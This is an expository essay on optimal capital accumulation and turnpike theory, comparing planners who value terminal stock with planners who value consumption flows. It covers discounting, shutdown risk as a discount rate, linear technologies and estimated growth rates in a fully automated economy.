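If the starting and final capital stocks are both below the golden-rule level of 17.2, capital rises toward that level and then falls. Ramsey's long-lived saver follows such a path, building up more than the bequest and then spending the excess. If one stock is below the golden-rule level and the other is above it, the path crosses that level once and, in a long plan, stays near it for a long time.

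The equation for x is accurate only near the golden rule, but the full equations produce the same pattern in this economy. HET Website's *Optimal Growth*, part of an online history of economic thought, describes the planner's problem as choosing how much to consume on the first day. If initial consumption is too low, capital builds up too fast and passes the required final stock, so people have given up consumption unnecessarily. If it is too high, capital doesn't reach the required stock by the last day. Each horizon has one right level of initial consumption, and as the horizon lengthens, that level approaches the right level for an infinite horizon.

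Even a demanding final target changes the plan little before the last decades. Suppose the planner must leave 60 units. Raising the stock from the golden-rule level of 17.2 to 60 takes 31 years with no consumption. A planner with logarithmic utility would never cut consumption to zero and so needs longer, but in a 300-year plan the stock still stays near the golden rule most of the time.

### Losses that add up

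Atsumi proved a turnpike theorem for this kind of objective in an economy with two goods, and David Gale and McKenzie later extended the method to many goods. Like Radner's proof for final stocks, the method penalizes every plan for time spent away from the turnpike. Here the penalty is an amount of utility for each year, and the penalties add up instead of multiplying as they do in Radner's proof.

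The one-good economy is enough to show the argument. At the golden rule, an extra unit of consumption adds 1/1.72, or 0.58, to utility. With this as the price of capital, each year's score is its utility plus 0.58 times whatever people add to the capital stock. No year can score more than 0.543, the utility at the golden rule, because output after depreciation is highest there and, at a price of 0.58, the best amount to consume is 1.72. A year's value loss is 0.543 minus its score.

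Holding the wrong stock causes a loss no matter how people divide output between consumption and investment. The loss is at least 0.039 a year at 10 units and at least 0.041 a year at 27 units. It is therefore at least 0.039 in any year when the stock is below 10 or above 27.

Suppose the planner starts with 8 units and must leave 8 after T years. The amounts added to the stock over the whole plan then cancel out, so total utility is 0.543 × T minus the sum of the value losses. The best plan must do at least as well as any simple alternative, such as this one:

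- consume 1 a year for 13.5 years, which brings the stock to 17.2
- hold the stock there until seven years before the end
- consume 3 a year until the stock is back at 8.

The early sacrifice lowers utility by 7.3 units compared with consuming 1.72 throughout, and the final seven years recover 3.9. The simple plan therefore finishes 3.4 short of 0.543 × T. The best plan cannot fall short by more than that, and each year outside the range loses at least 0.039, so the stock can be outside the range for at most 88 years, whether the plan lasts 200 years or 2,000. As with Radner's argument, the limit is loose. In a long plan, the stock is actually outside the range for between seven and eight years.

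Both proofs eliminate the horizon T. Radner divides out the growth factor raised to the power T that both plans contain, while Atsumi subtracts the T years of golden-rule utility common to both. The methods differ because a loss affects the final result differently in each problem. A terminal-stock planner reinvests everything, so in an economy with no fixed factor, a loss of 5% this year leaves 5% less at the end. A flow-utility planner who loses 0.05 of utility in any year, whether year 10 or year 300, has 0.05 less in the final total. Atsumi's proof relies on this equal weighting of dates, because discounting would shrink later losses and let a plan incur far more of them for the same total loss.

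The comparison plan is also harder to find. Radner's planner could throw away surplus goods and start on the turnpike at once. A planner with 8 units cannot reach 17.2 by throwing goods away, so the proof has to show that the planner can get there in a limited time and with a limited loss.

The same reasoning applies to plans that never end. Gale called a plan good if its running total never falls more than a fixed amount behind that of the golden rule. A plan that keeps returning to stocks far from 17.2 loses value without limit, so every good plan must converge to 17.2. Khan and Piazza describe how Gale used this convergence to prove that a best plan exists, a method he called "round-about".

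With several goods, some departures from the golden rule may lose no value. Suppose a hectare of trees yields nothing at age 1, 2 units of timber at age 2, 6 at age 3 and 7 at age 4, with ages in decades. Timber per decade of growth is highest at age 3, so the golden-rule forest has a third of its land under trees of each age up to 3 and yields 2 units per hectare every decade. A forest whose trees are all the same age yields 6 units per hectare every third decade, which is the same average. If utility is linear, this forest loses no value, and the forester has no reason to even out the ages. If utility is curved, steady harvests are better, so the same-age forest does lose value. Khan and Piazza prove that, under a condition on how the forester values timber, even a forester who must return the forest in its original state will keep it near the golden rule for most of a long tenancy.

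### When more capital is a waste

An economy below the golden rule has to give up consumption to move towards it. Raising capital from 8 units to 17.2 uses up 9.2 units of consumption and then adds 0.12 a year, so it takes 76 years to get the same amount back. People who weigh dates differently can disagree about whether to do it.

When an economy has more capital than the golden-rule level, everyone can agree to reduce it, because some generations gain and none loses. Suppose an economy would otherwise hold 30 units of capital for ever, with yearly output of 3.11, depreciation of 1.50 and consumption of 1.61. Cutting the stock to 17.2 frees 12.8 units to consume at once and raises consumption by about 0.11, to 1.72, in every year after that.

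If the capital consists of machines that can't be consumed, people can stop replacing them. The stock then takes 11 years to shrink to 17.2. During that time people can consume all output, which falls from 3.11 to 2.58 a year but stays far above 1.61.

The Phelps-Koopmans theorem generalises this. If a path's stock stays above the golden-rule level by at least some fixed margin from some date on, the path is inefficient, meaning that another feasible path gives at least as much consumption at every date and more at some date. Phelps conjectured the result in 1962. He published it in 1965 with a proof that Koopmans had supplied, as Ray recounts in *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality*.

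*Inefficiency and the Golden Rule* (Mitra and Ray, 2012) gives a short version of the proof. If a path's stock stays at least 2 units above the golden rule from year 50 on, people can consume 2 extra units in year 50 and keep the stock 2 units lower in every year from then on. The smaller stock is still no lower than the golden rule, and at or above that level a smaller stock leaves at least as much output after upkeep, so consumption never has to fall below its old level.

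The argument makes no use of utility, curvature or discounting, so anyone who prefers more consumption to less must accept it. But it settles very little, because efficiency is a weak standard. Mitra and Ray point out that a society that consumes all its capital in the first period and leaves nothing for later is also efficient, since any other path would give the first period less.

The theorem also requires a future without end. If there is a final date, a planner might have good reason to hold 30 units for a while, for instance on the way to a required final stock of 60. Returns must also diminish in the right way. Suppose a large factory becomes worthwhile only above a certain size, so that output after upkeep peaks at the golden rule, falls, and then rises again for a stretch before the ceiling. Mitra and Ray prove that the theorem fails in every such case, however short the stretch.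 They construct a path that alternates forever between a stock just above the golden rule and one on the rising stretch. A rival path with slightly less capital produces less during the second phase, so if it matches the original's consumption, its stock falls further and further behind until it can no longer match it.

A terminal-stock planner would reject the advice to cut the stock even in the simple economy. In the theorem, waste means consumption that people could have had without giving up any at another date. Under a terminal-stock objective, that consumption has no value, so cutting the stock from 30 to 17.2 only loses capital that could have grown towards 89.4. A flow-utility planner who took over an economy at the ceiling could free 72 units of capital, equal to 42 years of golden-rule consumption, and people could then consume 1.72 a year instead of nothing. The terminal-stock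 planner would count the same 72 units as a loss of four-fifths of what the plan had achieved.

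## When later consumption is discounted: the modified golden rule

A planner who gives every date the same weight will build the capital stock up to the golden rule, even if the extra consumption takes 76 years to make up for the sacrifice. A planner who discounts later consumption may stop at a smaller stock. Suppose the discount rate is 5% a year and the economy holds 6.1 units of capital, which allows consumption of 1.52 a year forever. Moving to the golden-rule stock of 17.2 would use up 11.1 units and raise consumption by 0.20 a year. At 5%, an endless 0.20 a year is worth only 4 units today, so the planner leaves the stock where it is.

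The same calculation for a single unit of capital shows where the planner stops. One more unit adds f′(k) − δ to consumption every year, and at a discount rate of ρ that endless stream is worth (f′(k) − δ)/ρ today. Building the unit pays as long as this is above 1. The planner therefore settles where

f′(k) = δ + ρ,

which is the modified golden rule. In the running example:

| Discount rate ρ | Stock at which the planner settles | Yearly consumption there | Share of output saved | Save-everything ceiling ÷ stock |
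|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.2 | 1.72 | 33% | 5.2 |
| 0.02 | 10.4 | 1.66 | 24% | 8.6 |
| 0.05 | 6.1 | 1.52 | 17% | 15 |
| 0.10 | 3.3 | 1.32 | 11% | 27 |
| 0.20 | 1.5 | 1.08 | 7% | 58 |

In the table, capital falls much faster than consumption as the discount rate rises. A discount rate of 2% cuts the capital stock by 40% but long-run consumption by only 3%, because sustainable consumption changes little near its peak. A terminal-stock planner still heads for the ceiling of 89.4 whatever the discount rate, so discounting widens the gap between the two planners' stocks. At 5%, the ceiling is about 15 times the flow-utility planner's stock.

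If the economy starts at the golden rule, a planner with a 5% discount rate runs down the capital stock. People consume more than 1.72 for some years, and everyone after them consumes close to 1.52. The plan is still efficient, since later generations could have more only if earlier ones had less.

A negative discount rate gives later consumption more weight. At ρ = −0.02, the condition gives a capital stock of 37, which is above the golden-rule level, and holding that much capital forever is wasteful. Koopmans found that zero is the lowest discount rate at which a plan with no end date has a best path.

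Ramsey conjectured, and Robert Becker proved in 1980, that when households in a market discount at different rates, the most patient ones end up with all the capital. If the return is 2% a year, a household with a 2% discount rate is content to keep its wealth, while one with a 5% rate prefers to spend what it has. The economy then settles at a capital stock of 10.4, which the patient household would choose alone.

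### When to consume and when to wait

The resting stock doesn't show how the planner gets there. For that, economists compare consumption at neighbouring dates. *Dynamic optimization*, a textbook chapter for graduate students, presents the comparison as a test on three dates: keep the first and last stocks fixed and choose the best stock in between. *Dynamic optimization* sets the cost of saving one more unit, which is the utility lost today, equal to the benefit, which is the discounted utility of what that unit returns later. With yearly periods, this gives

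u′(today) = u′(next year) × (1 + f′(k) − δ) / (1 + ρ),

where u′ is the value of an extra unit of consumption and k is next year's stock. This is the Euler condition, named after the mathematician Leonhard Euler. In continuous time, with curvature θ, it becomes

dc/dt = (c/θ) × (f′(k) − δ − ρ).

Consumption rises while the return on capital after depreciation is above the discount rate, and falls while it is below. At a capital stock of 8, that return is 3.3%. With logarithmic utility, a planner with a 2% discount rate raises consumption by 1.3% a year, and one with a 5% rate cuts it by 1.7% a year. Starting from the same capital and technology, the first planner builds the stock up towards 10.4 and the second runs it down towards 6.1.

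The condition determines only how consumption changes over time, so the planner must still find the one right starting level. *Optimal capital accumulation* (Groth, 2017) shows that in a plan with no end date, if initial consumption is too low, the capital stock rises past the golden-rule level and stays above it, and if it is too high, capital runs out in a finite time. From a capital stock of 8, the right starting level is 1.12 a year with no discounting, about 1.4 at a discount rate of 2%, and about 1.8 at 5%.

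Those figures correspond to saving 44%, 29% and 10% of output. The shares then move towards the long-run levels in the table, falling to 33% and 24% for the two planners who are building up capital and rising to 17% for the one who is running it down. More generally, with logarithmic utility and output of the form k^α, the saving share falls steadily if the economy starts below its resting stock and rises steadily if it starts above. Spear and Young found this result in Cass's 1965 thesis, where Cass credited it to a fellow student, Harl Ryder. Cass left the passage out of the published article.

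### What curvature changes

The curvature of utility, θ, appears in the Euler condition but not in the modified golden rule, because consumption is constant at the steady-state capital stock. Curvature therefore affects only how fast the economy approaches that stock.

To find the speed at ρ = 0.05, let x be the stock's distance from 6.1 and y the distance of consumption from 1.52. Near the resting point, with logarithmic utility,

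dx/dt = 0.05x − y, and dy/dt = −0.0167x.

Together these give λ² − 0.05λ − 0.0167 = 0, whose roots are −0.107 and 0.157. As before, the negative root corresponds to the starting stock and the positive root to the required final stock.

| Curvature θ | Resting stock | Years for the starting stock's influence to halve | Years for the final stock's influence to halve, counting back |
|---|---|---|---|
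| 0.5 | 6.1 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 10.0 | 5.8 |

Without discounting, the two roots had the same size, so a long plan approached the turnpike and left it at the same pace. With discounting, the path leaves faster than it arrives because of the term 0.05x. At the golden rule, a little extra capital adds nothing to output after depreciation, but at the modified golden rule each extra unit still adds 0.05 a year. A surplus of capital therefore tends to grow and a shortage tends to deepen, which slows movement towards the turnpike and speeds up movement away from it.

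In a 100-year plan where the stock starts and must end 2 units below the turnpike, it comes within 0.2 units of the turnpike after about 22 years and stays that close until about 15 years before the end. It is closest around year 58. In the undiscounted problem, it would be closest at the midpoint, year 50.

### Growing populations and better technology

Curvature does affect the resting stock once technology improves. Suppose the population grows at rate n and each worker's productivity at rate g. The stock can then settle only relative to effective labour, which is the number of workers multiplied by their productivity. If k is capital per unit of effective labour, and the planner discounts utility per person at rate ρ, Groth's formula is, for small rates,

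f′(k) = δ + ρ + n + θg.

The new term θg appears because future generations will be richer. If consumption grows at rate g, the value of an extra unit falls at rate θg, so saving for later generations brings less benefit even when the planner cares about all generations equally.

With n = 1% and g = 2%, the running example has a golden-rule stock of 8.5 per unit of effective labour. A planner with ρ = 2% settles at 6.1 if θ is 1 and at 4.6 if θ is 2. A planner with θ = 2 and no discounting also settles at 6.1, so a stock below the golden-rule level is not by itself evidence that a planner is impatient.

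In the formula, the planner values utility per person, regardless of each generation's size. If the planner instead weights each generation by its size and also discounts at a rate R, the growing weight of later generations cancels the n, leaving f′(k) = δ + R + θg. Population growth then has no effect on the capital the planner wants for each worker.

### Plans with a last day

In *Optimum Growth in an Aggregative Model of Capital Accumulation*, Cass (1966) proved that the modified golden rule is a turnpike for plans of finite length. The planner starts with any positive capital stock, must leave at least a specified stock at the end, and maximizes total discounted utility over the plan. For any chosen distance, if the plan is long enough, the best path stays within that distance of the modified golden rule most of the time.

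QuantEcon's *Cass-Koopmans Model*, an online lecture with working code, computes such paths by adjusting first-period consumption until the plan ends with the target capital stock. In the lecture's example, the resting stock is 9.6, the planner starts with a third of that, and no capital needs to be left at the end. The lecture compares plans of 25, 50, 150 and 250 periods. In longer plans, the stock gets closer to 9.6 and stays near it for longer.

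Discounting also changes which generations give up consumption to meet an ambitious final target. Suppose a planner with ρ = 0.05 must leave 60 units after 300 years. Raising the stock from 6.1 to 60 takes 38 years even with no consumption, so the planner must start at least that long before the end. But utility in year 270 gets about a millionth of the weight of utility today, so the planner puts nearly all of the sacrifice on the last few generations. With logarithmic utility, their consumption falls by almost 8% a year as the stock nears 60.

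The theorem also helps in solving models of changing economies. The method in *A framework for analyzing nonstationary models* (2020) is to assume that the economy settles down at some remote date and solve backwards from there. Because of the turnpike property, this assumption barely affects the solution for the early years.

### A case with an exact answer

Most of these paths require a computer or an approximation, but one case has a simple formula. In this case, each period is long enough, perhaps a generation, for capital k to wear out completely. Output is k^(1/3), utility is logarithmic, and people divide output between consumption and next period's capital. Nakano and Nishimura (2024), in *Optimal longevity of a dynasty*, solve this problem for any number of periods, with or without discounting.

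Without discounting, the solution comes from working backwards:

- In the last period, saving has no use, so the planner consumes everything.
- With one period to come, capital of k will yield consumption of k^(1/3), whose logarithm is one third of log k. Saving therefore has a weight of 1/3 against a weight of 1 for consumption now, and the planner saves (1/3) ÷ (4/3), or 25% of output.
- With two periods to come, the capital also helps to produce the capital for the period after. The weight on saving rises to 1/3 + 1/9, and the planner saves 4/13, or 30.8%.
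- With three periods to come, the weight is 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27, and the planner saves 13/40, or 32.5%.

As the number of periods grows, the weight approaches 1/2 and the saving share approaches one third. A planner with three periods to come already saves almost as much as one with a thousand.

The next table compares this planner's stock over eight periods with that of a planner who saves everything. Both stocks are percentages of the golden-rule stock and start at 1%.

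| Start of period | Share of output the flow-utility planner saves | Flow-utility planner's stock | Stock if the planner saves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 22% | 65% |
| 3 | 33.2% | 60% | 259% |
| 4 | 33.1% | 84% | 412% |
| 5 | 32.5% | 94% | 481% |
| 6 | 30.8% | 95% | 506% |
| 7 | 25.0% | 91% | 515% |
| 8 | 0% | 73% | 518% |
| After the end | – | 0% | 519% |

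At first, both planners accumulate fast. The flow-utility planner multiplies the stock by 22 in one period, because capital is so scarce that even a third of output is far more than the existing stock. Its behaviour in that period could be mistaken for that of a planner who cares only about capital. Later, the flow-utility planner levels off just below the golden rule and then consumes the whole stock, while the other planner goes on to more than five times the golden-rule stock.

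With discounting, each 1/3 in the calculation is multiplied by the weight of the next period relative to the current one. A weight of one half is equivalent to discounting at 2.3% a year over a 30-year generation. With that weight, a planner with many periods left saves a sixth of output instead of a third, and the capital stock levels off at 35% of its golden-rule level.

In this example the saving share doesn't depend on how much capital the planner has. That is a special feature of combining logarithmic utility with this form of output and complete depreciation. In the running example, where capital lasts longer, the share varies with the capital stock.

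### A constant risk of being shut down

A planner who cares no less about later dates may still act as if they discount the future, because they might not live to enjoy it. Menahem Yaari analysed saving by people with uncertain lifespans in 1965. The simplest case is a risk of dying that stays constant over time.

Suppose that in any short stretch of time the planner faces a chance of being shut down equal to h per year. The chance of still operating at date t is e^(−ht). If nothing after the shutdown counts, utility at date t contributes to the expected total only with that probability, so the planner maximises

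∫ e^(−ρt) × e^(−ht) × u(c(t)) dt = ∫ e^(−(ρ+h)t) u(c(t)) dt.

The yearly risk of shutdown, h, adds to the discount rate, ρ, so the planner settles at the capital stock where f′(k) = δ + ρ + h. A planner with no impatience and a 5% yearly risk of shutdown holds 6.1 units of capital, the same as a planner who is certain to continue but discounts at 5%.

An uncertain end therefore has a different effect from a known one. A planner with no impatience who knows that the plan ends in exactly 100 years moves towards the golden-rule stock of 17.2 and runs it down near the end. If the same planner instead faces a 1% risk each year that the plan will end, its expected length is still 100 years, but the planner settles at a stock of 13.1 and never runs it down, because the risk of ending stays the same every year.

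Some people think this is the only good reason to discount the welfare of future generations. Groth attributes that view to the Stern Review, a 2007 British report on the economics of climate change, which discounted only for the small chance that humanity will die out. He puts the resulting discount rate at considerably less than 0.1% a year. Even at 0.1%, the resting stock in the running example would be 16.7, only 3% below the golden-rule stock.

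The equivalence holds only if the planner cannot influence the risk. If a larger stock made a shutdown less likely, capital would have a second benefit that the formula leaves out, and the planner would want more of it. Under a terminal-stock objective, by contrast, a constant risk has no more effect than discounting does, provided that a shutdown before the final date scores zero.

### Many goods and the limits of the value-loss proof

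With one good and diminishing returns, the Euler condition is enough to show that the stock moves steadily to the modified golden rule at any positive discount rate. With many goods, the proofs without discounting rely on comparing a plan's value losses with the value given up to reach the turnpike. That comparison can fail under discounting, because even a loss repeated in every period has a finite discounted sum.

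The running example shows the problem, although in that case the Euler condition solves it. At ρ = 0.05, a planner who never holds between 4 and 9 units loses at least 0.0196 of utility a year. Discounted and summed over all future years, that minimum loss is only 0.0196/0.05, or 0.39. A planner who starts with 2 units could instead follow a simple plan of consuming 0.8 a year until the stock reaches 6.1, which takes about seven and a half years. That plan has a discounted value loss of about 1.3. The value-loss argument therefore can't rule out a plan that stays away from the turnpike for ever, because such a plan could appear to lose less than the simple one.

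José Scheinkman, and Cass with Karl Shell, finally recovered a general result for many goods in 1976. They proved that the best path converges to the modified golden rule if the planner is patient enough. Scheinkman first showed that when the discount rate is close to zero, losses keep nearly their full weight for a long time, so the path has to come near the turnpike at least once. He then showed that if the path comes near enough, it can't leave again.

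McKenzie later used a measure that shows the role of patience. It is the sum, over all goods, of the gap between a good's price and its turnpike price times the gap between its stock and its turnpike stock. On a best path, this total is never above zero, because unusually plentiful goods tend to have unusually low prices. Each period away from the turnpike raises the total by at least the value lost, while discounting can lower it by ρ times the total's size.

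Suppose the total starts at −10 and each period away from the turnpike brings a loss of at least 0.2, which raises the total by the same amount. At a discount rate of 1% per period, discounting could lower the total by up to 0.1, so it still rises by at least 0.1 each period. Because the total can't pass zero, the path must come near the turnpike within 100 periods. At 5%, discounting could lower the total by 0.5, which is more than the 0.2 increase, so the argument no longer limits how long the path can stay away.

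Kolokoltsov and Yang (2012), in *The turnpike theorems for Markov games*, distinguish two kinds of result for patient planners. In an asymptotic theorem, the path converges to the turnpike. In a neighbourhood theorem, it comes within a chosen distance of the turnpike and stays there, and a smaller distance requires a more patient planner. The patience required also varies between economies. Kolokoltsov and Yang report that, for paths starting near the turnpike, Luigi Montrucchio found a threshold that allows more discounting when utility curves more strongly with the stocks.

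Bewley (1980), in *An Integration of Equilibrium Theory and Turnpike Theory*, applied these methods to competitive economies, which also settle into a steady state if all households share a low enough discount rate. If discounting is strong, the best path in an economy with many goods may cycle for ever or move irregularly without settling.

### When returns do not diminish throughout

The one-good result also relied on diminishing returns, which not all production has at every scale. A railway with half its track laid carries few passengers, so the last stretch may add far more than the first. If returns rise at first and diminish later, where the economy ends up can depend on its starting stock. Dechert and Nishimura showed in 1983 that very patient planners still build up to a high resting stock and very impatient ones run the economy down to nothing. For planners in between, there is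 a critical stock above which they build and below which they let the stock run down, because the high returns are too distant to be worth the wait.

With diminishing returns, a planner who discounts later consumption never permanently holds more than the golden-rule stock, because the modified golden-rule stock is always smaller. Ray found that when returns can follow almost any pattern, whether this remains true depends on the shape of utility.

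If the best path settles down to a constant stock, that stock is never above the golden rule, whatever the curvature of utility or production. (If several stocks give the same highest sustainable consumption, the upper limit is the smallest of them.) A planner whose stock settled any higher would gain by consuming the excess. The path must settle down if extra consumption is always worth less the more people already have, however slight that effect. So if the planner's utility has any curvature of this kind, unusual production alone can't lead to a long-run stock above the golden rule.

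Ray constructs an exception in which utility does not meet that condition. In one version of his economy, the golden-rule stock is 1 and allows consumption of about 0.96 per period. The planner's utility is close to zero until consumption reaches 1.85 and then jumps. Steady consumption of 0.96 is therefore almost worthless, and consuming 1.85 from a stock of 1 would leave so little capital that recovery would take many periods. A planner who starts with 2.95 units does best to alternate forever between consuming 1.85, which leaves 2 units, and consuming nothing, which brings the stock back to 2.95.

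The capital stock never falls below twice the golden-rule level, even though the planner discounts later consumption and cares only about consumption. Ray proves that such economies exist whenever the next period has more than about 75% of the weight of the current one. In each of them, the planner holds the extra capital because utility rises in jumps, and only a large stock can produce enough consumption for a jump every second period.

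## When resources can multiply without limit

The golden rule and the modified golden rule both depend on a fixed factor, which makes returns to capital diminish. If machines did all the work, including making more machines, and land and materials were plentiful, a large stock of machines would earn the same rate of return as a small one. Economists call this a linear technology. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) shows how full automation could produce one. In the paper's simplest case, growth depends on how many machines one machine can build in a year.

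If r is the return after depreciation, the stock changes according to

dk/dt = rk − c.

A terminal-stock planner consumes nothing, so the stock grows at rate r until the last day, with no upper limit. There is also no golden-rule stock, because a stock of k supports consumption of rk forever and a larger stock always allows more. At a return of 5%, 20 units of capital allow consumption of 1 unit a year, and 2,000 units allow 100.

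### Growth in place of a resting stock

The Euler condition still determines how the flow-utility planner spreads consumption over time, but the return is now the same at every stock:

dc/dt = (c/θ) × (r − ρ).

If r is above ρ, consumption therefore grows for ever at the rate

g = (r − ρ)/θ.

In an endless plan, the stock has to grow at this rate too. If it grew more slowly, consumption would eventually exhaust it. If it grew faster, the planner would be building up capital that nobody ever consumed. The planner therefore consumes a constant share of the stock each year. Call this share m. The stock then grows at r − m, and setting that equal to g gives

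m = r − (r − ρ)/θ = (ρ − (1 − θ)r)/θ.

With a return of 5% and a starting stock of 1:

| Planner | Growth rate of the stock | Share of the stock consumed each year | Stock after a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-stock | 5% | 0 | 148 |
| Flow-utility, ρ = 0, θ = 2 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 12 |
| Flow-utility, ρ = 2%, θ = 1 | 3% | 2% | 20 |
| Flow-utility, ρ = 2%, θ = 2 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 4.5 |
| Flow-utility, ρ = 2%, θ = 0.5 | 6%, which is impossible | −1% | No best plan |

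Here the curvature of utility permanently changes the growth rate, whereas with a fixed factor and no technical progress it changed only how quickly the planner reached the resting stock. Even without discounting, a planner with θ = 2 chooses only half the growth rate of the terminal-stock planner.

The starting stock also has a permanent effect. If two flow-utility planners have the same tastes but start with 1 unit and 2 units, the second will always have twice as much as the first, whereas in the running example their stocks would have converged. Long plans here have the same growth rate and consumption share, but their stocks don't approach a common level.

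When the return rises, a planner whose utility has curvature θ above 1 consumes a larger share of the stock, while one with θ below 1 consumes a smaller share. With logarithmic utility, the share stays at ρ whatever the return. Trammell and Korinek also consider technology that keeps raising the return. If curvature stays bounded as people get richer, saving cannot fall fast enough to prevent growth from accelerating.

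### When waiting always looks better

In the table's last row, the Euler condition requires consumption to grow at 6% a year, but even an economy that consumes nothing grows at only 5%. However little people consumed at first, consumption would at some date exceed everything the economy had. An endless plan therefore exists only if g is below r, which is the same as m being positive:

ρ > (1 − θ)r.

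When this condition fails, the planner can always do better by waiting. Suppose a planner with ρ = 2% and θ = 0.5 starts consuming 1% of the stock every year now. Waiting ten years to start would raise consumption by 10.5% at every later date. Giving up a decade of consumption is a large loss, but the discounted total catches up after about two centuries and stays ahead. By the same reasoning, waiting twenty years is better than waiting ten, and thirty is better than twenty. A planner who kept postponing for this reason would never consume anything, which is the worst possible plan.

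A similar condition applies when there are many stocks. *An optimal control problem with state constraints in a spatio-temporal economic growth* (2023) studies capital spread over a network of places. Its assumptions for a unique best plan with finite utility include the same inequality, with a single growth rate for the whole network in place of r.

With logarithmic utility, any positive discount rate is enough. With θ above 1, an endless plan exists even without discounting.

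### How much to consume with τ years left

A last day rules out endless waiting. To find the best plan, work out how much capital each future meal requires today. One unit of consumption s years from now requires e^(−rs) units today, because that amount will have grown to one unit by then. If current consumption is c and grows at rate g, then the consumption of all the remaining τ years requires a stock of

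k = ∫ c·e^(gs)·e^(−rs) ds, from s = 0 to s = τ.

Since r − g = m, the integral equals c(1 − e^(−mτ))/m. A planner who need not leave anything behind uses the whole stock, so

c/k = m/(1 − e^(−mτ)).

When m is zero, as it is with logarithmic utility and no discounting, the right-hand side becomes 1/τ. A planner with 50 years left consumes at a yearly rate of 1/50 of the stock, and one with 10 years left at 1/10. The next table gives the share for three planners who don't discount, with a return of 5%.

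| Years left | θ = 0.5 (m = −5%) | θ = 1 (m = 0) | θ = 2 (m = 2.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.0002% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 0.03% | 1% | 2.7% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 2% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 2.9% | 5% | 6.4% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 10% | 11.3% |

The planner with θ = 2 consumes close to 2.5% of its stock for most of a long plan, as it would in an endless plan, and its stock grows half as fast as the terminal-stock planner's. Halfway through a 200-year plan, its stock is 8% of the terminal-stock planner's.

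With θ = 0.5, the flow-utility planner consumes almost nothing for most of the plan, and halfway through it holds 99% of the terminal-stock planner's stock. In a long plan with τ years left, the ratio between the two stocks is close to

1 − e^(−|m|τ).

The ratio is still 90% with 46 years left and falls to half only with 14 years left. These figures barely depend on the length of the plan, so in a 1,000-year plan the two stocks stay within 1% of each other for about 900 years. During that time, the planner who values only consumption accumulates resources much like one who places no value on consumption.

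The inequality from the endless plan determines whether a flow-utility planner behaves this way. If ρ is below (1 − θ)r, m is negative and the planner imitates a terminal-stock planner until near the end. When θ is below 1, a higher return makes this condition easier to meet. At θ = 0.5, the discount rate must be below 2.5% if the return is 5%, but only below 25% if the return is 50%. A planner with θ above 1 can meet the condition only if it gives later utility more weight than present utility.

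Logarithmic utility without discounting is the borderline case. With τ years left, the stock grows at r − 1/τ, which is close to r while the end is far away. But the small annual differences accumulate, and the planner's stock equals the terminal-stock planner's multiplied by the fraction of the plan remaining, so it is half as large at the halfway point. At a return of 5%, this planner's stock peaks 20 years before the end.

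Requiring a final stock changes the plan little. A planner who must leave 1,000 units after 100 years can set aside 6.7 units today, let them grow, and apply the formula to the rest.

### Invest everything, then consume everything

If utility is linear and the return exceeds the discount rate, a planner who can consume capital directly will wait until the last moment and then consume the whole stock. Most capital can't be consumed directly, though. Suppose instead that people can consume output but not machines, machines never wear out, and the planner doesn't discount.

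With τ years left, a unit of output can either give one unit of consumption now or become a machine that yields r units a year until the end. The machine yields rτ in total, which is more than 1 as long as τ is above 1/r. The planner therefore invests all output until 1/r years before the end and consumes all output from then on. (Before the switch, reinvesting the machine's output is better still, which strengthens the case for building it.)

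At a return of 5%, the switch comes 20 years before the end. In a 100-year plan that starts with 1 unit, both planners do the same thing for the first 80 years, and the stock reaches 54.6. The planner who values consumption then keeps the stock at that level while people consume 2.73 a year. The terminal-stock planner keeps accumulating and finishes with 148.4. The terminal-stock planner's final stock is e (about 2.7) times as large for any return r, provided that the plan lasts at least 1/r years.

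Discounting makes the planner switch from investing to consuming earlier. At a discount rate of 3%, the value of a machine's remaining output falls to one unit of present consumption about 30 years before the end, so the planner stops investing then. If the discount rate is at or above the return, no machine is worth building. Huong, Yao and Yen (2020), in *Optimal Processes in a Parametric Optimal Economic Growth Model*, find a similar result for economies with low productivity, where expanding production does not raise society's total satisfaction from consumption.

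If the plan has a last day, a best plan exists for every value of θ from 0 up to 1, even where no best endless plan does. *Solution Existence Theorems for Finite Horizon Optimal Economic Growth Problems* (2020) proves this for linear production with utility that is either linear or a power of consumption. Finding the best plan can be harder than proving it exists. In *Optimal Economic Growth Models with Nonlinear Utility Functions*, Huong, Yao and Yen give explicit solutions for linear production and curved utility, but leave one range of productivity as an open problem.

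### An economy that builds itself

The value of r strongly affects how far apart the two planners end up. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimated it for a fully automated US economy in the 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He used government statistics to answer von Neumann's question of how fast an economy can grow when people reinvest all output.

Input-output tables record what each industry buys from the others, such as the dollars of steel and electricity that go into each dollar of cars. Binder started from the 2017 US tables, which cover 398 industries. He added the buildings and equipment each industry needs per dollar of output, and the rate at which they wear out. He then calculated the economy's von Neumann path, on which machinery makes up 17% of output instead of today's 1%, and construction 20% instead of 5%.

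Machines also have to replace the workers. Binder assumes that a humanoid robot body costs $30,000 and that one server can replace the mental work of more than a hundred workers. He then adds costlier mining and energy, and an average delay of one month before new equipment is used and six months before new buildings are. Each row of the table adds one of these factors to the rows above it.

| Included in the estimate | Growth rate if plants run day and night with normal downtime | Growth rate if plants never stop |
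|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays in building and installation | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 0.57 |

These are continuous rates per year. At 0.59 the economy grows by 80% in a year and doubles every 1.2 years, and at 0.95 it doubles every nine months. If robots cost ten times as much and each worker's replacement needed ten times as much computing, the 0.79 in the second row would fall to 0.46, so fast growth doesn't depend on very cheap robots.

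The estimate assumes that AI can do every job but that production methods otherwise stay as they are. Binder regards it as conservative, because today's factories suit human workers and human wages. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, also expect growth to speed up as production moves from human workers directed by AI to autonomous robot factories and then to nanotechnology. Growth could also be slower than estimated, because even 398 industries are broad averages, and a narrow bottleneck that holds back the whole economy, such as the equipment for making advanced chips, might not appear in the tables.

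### Once people consume

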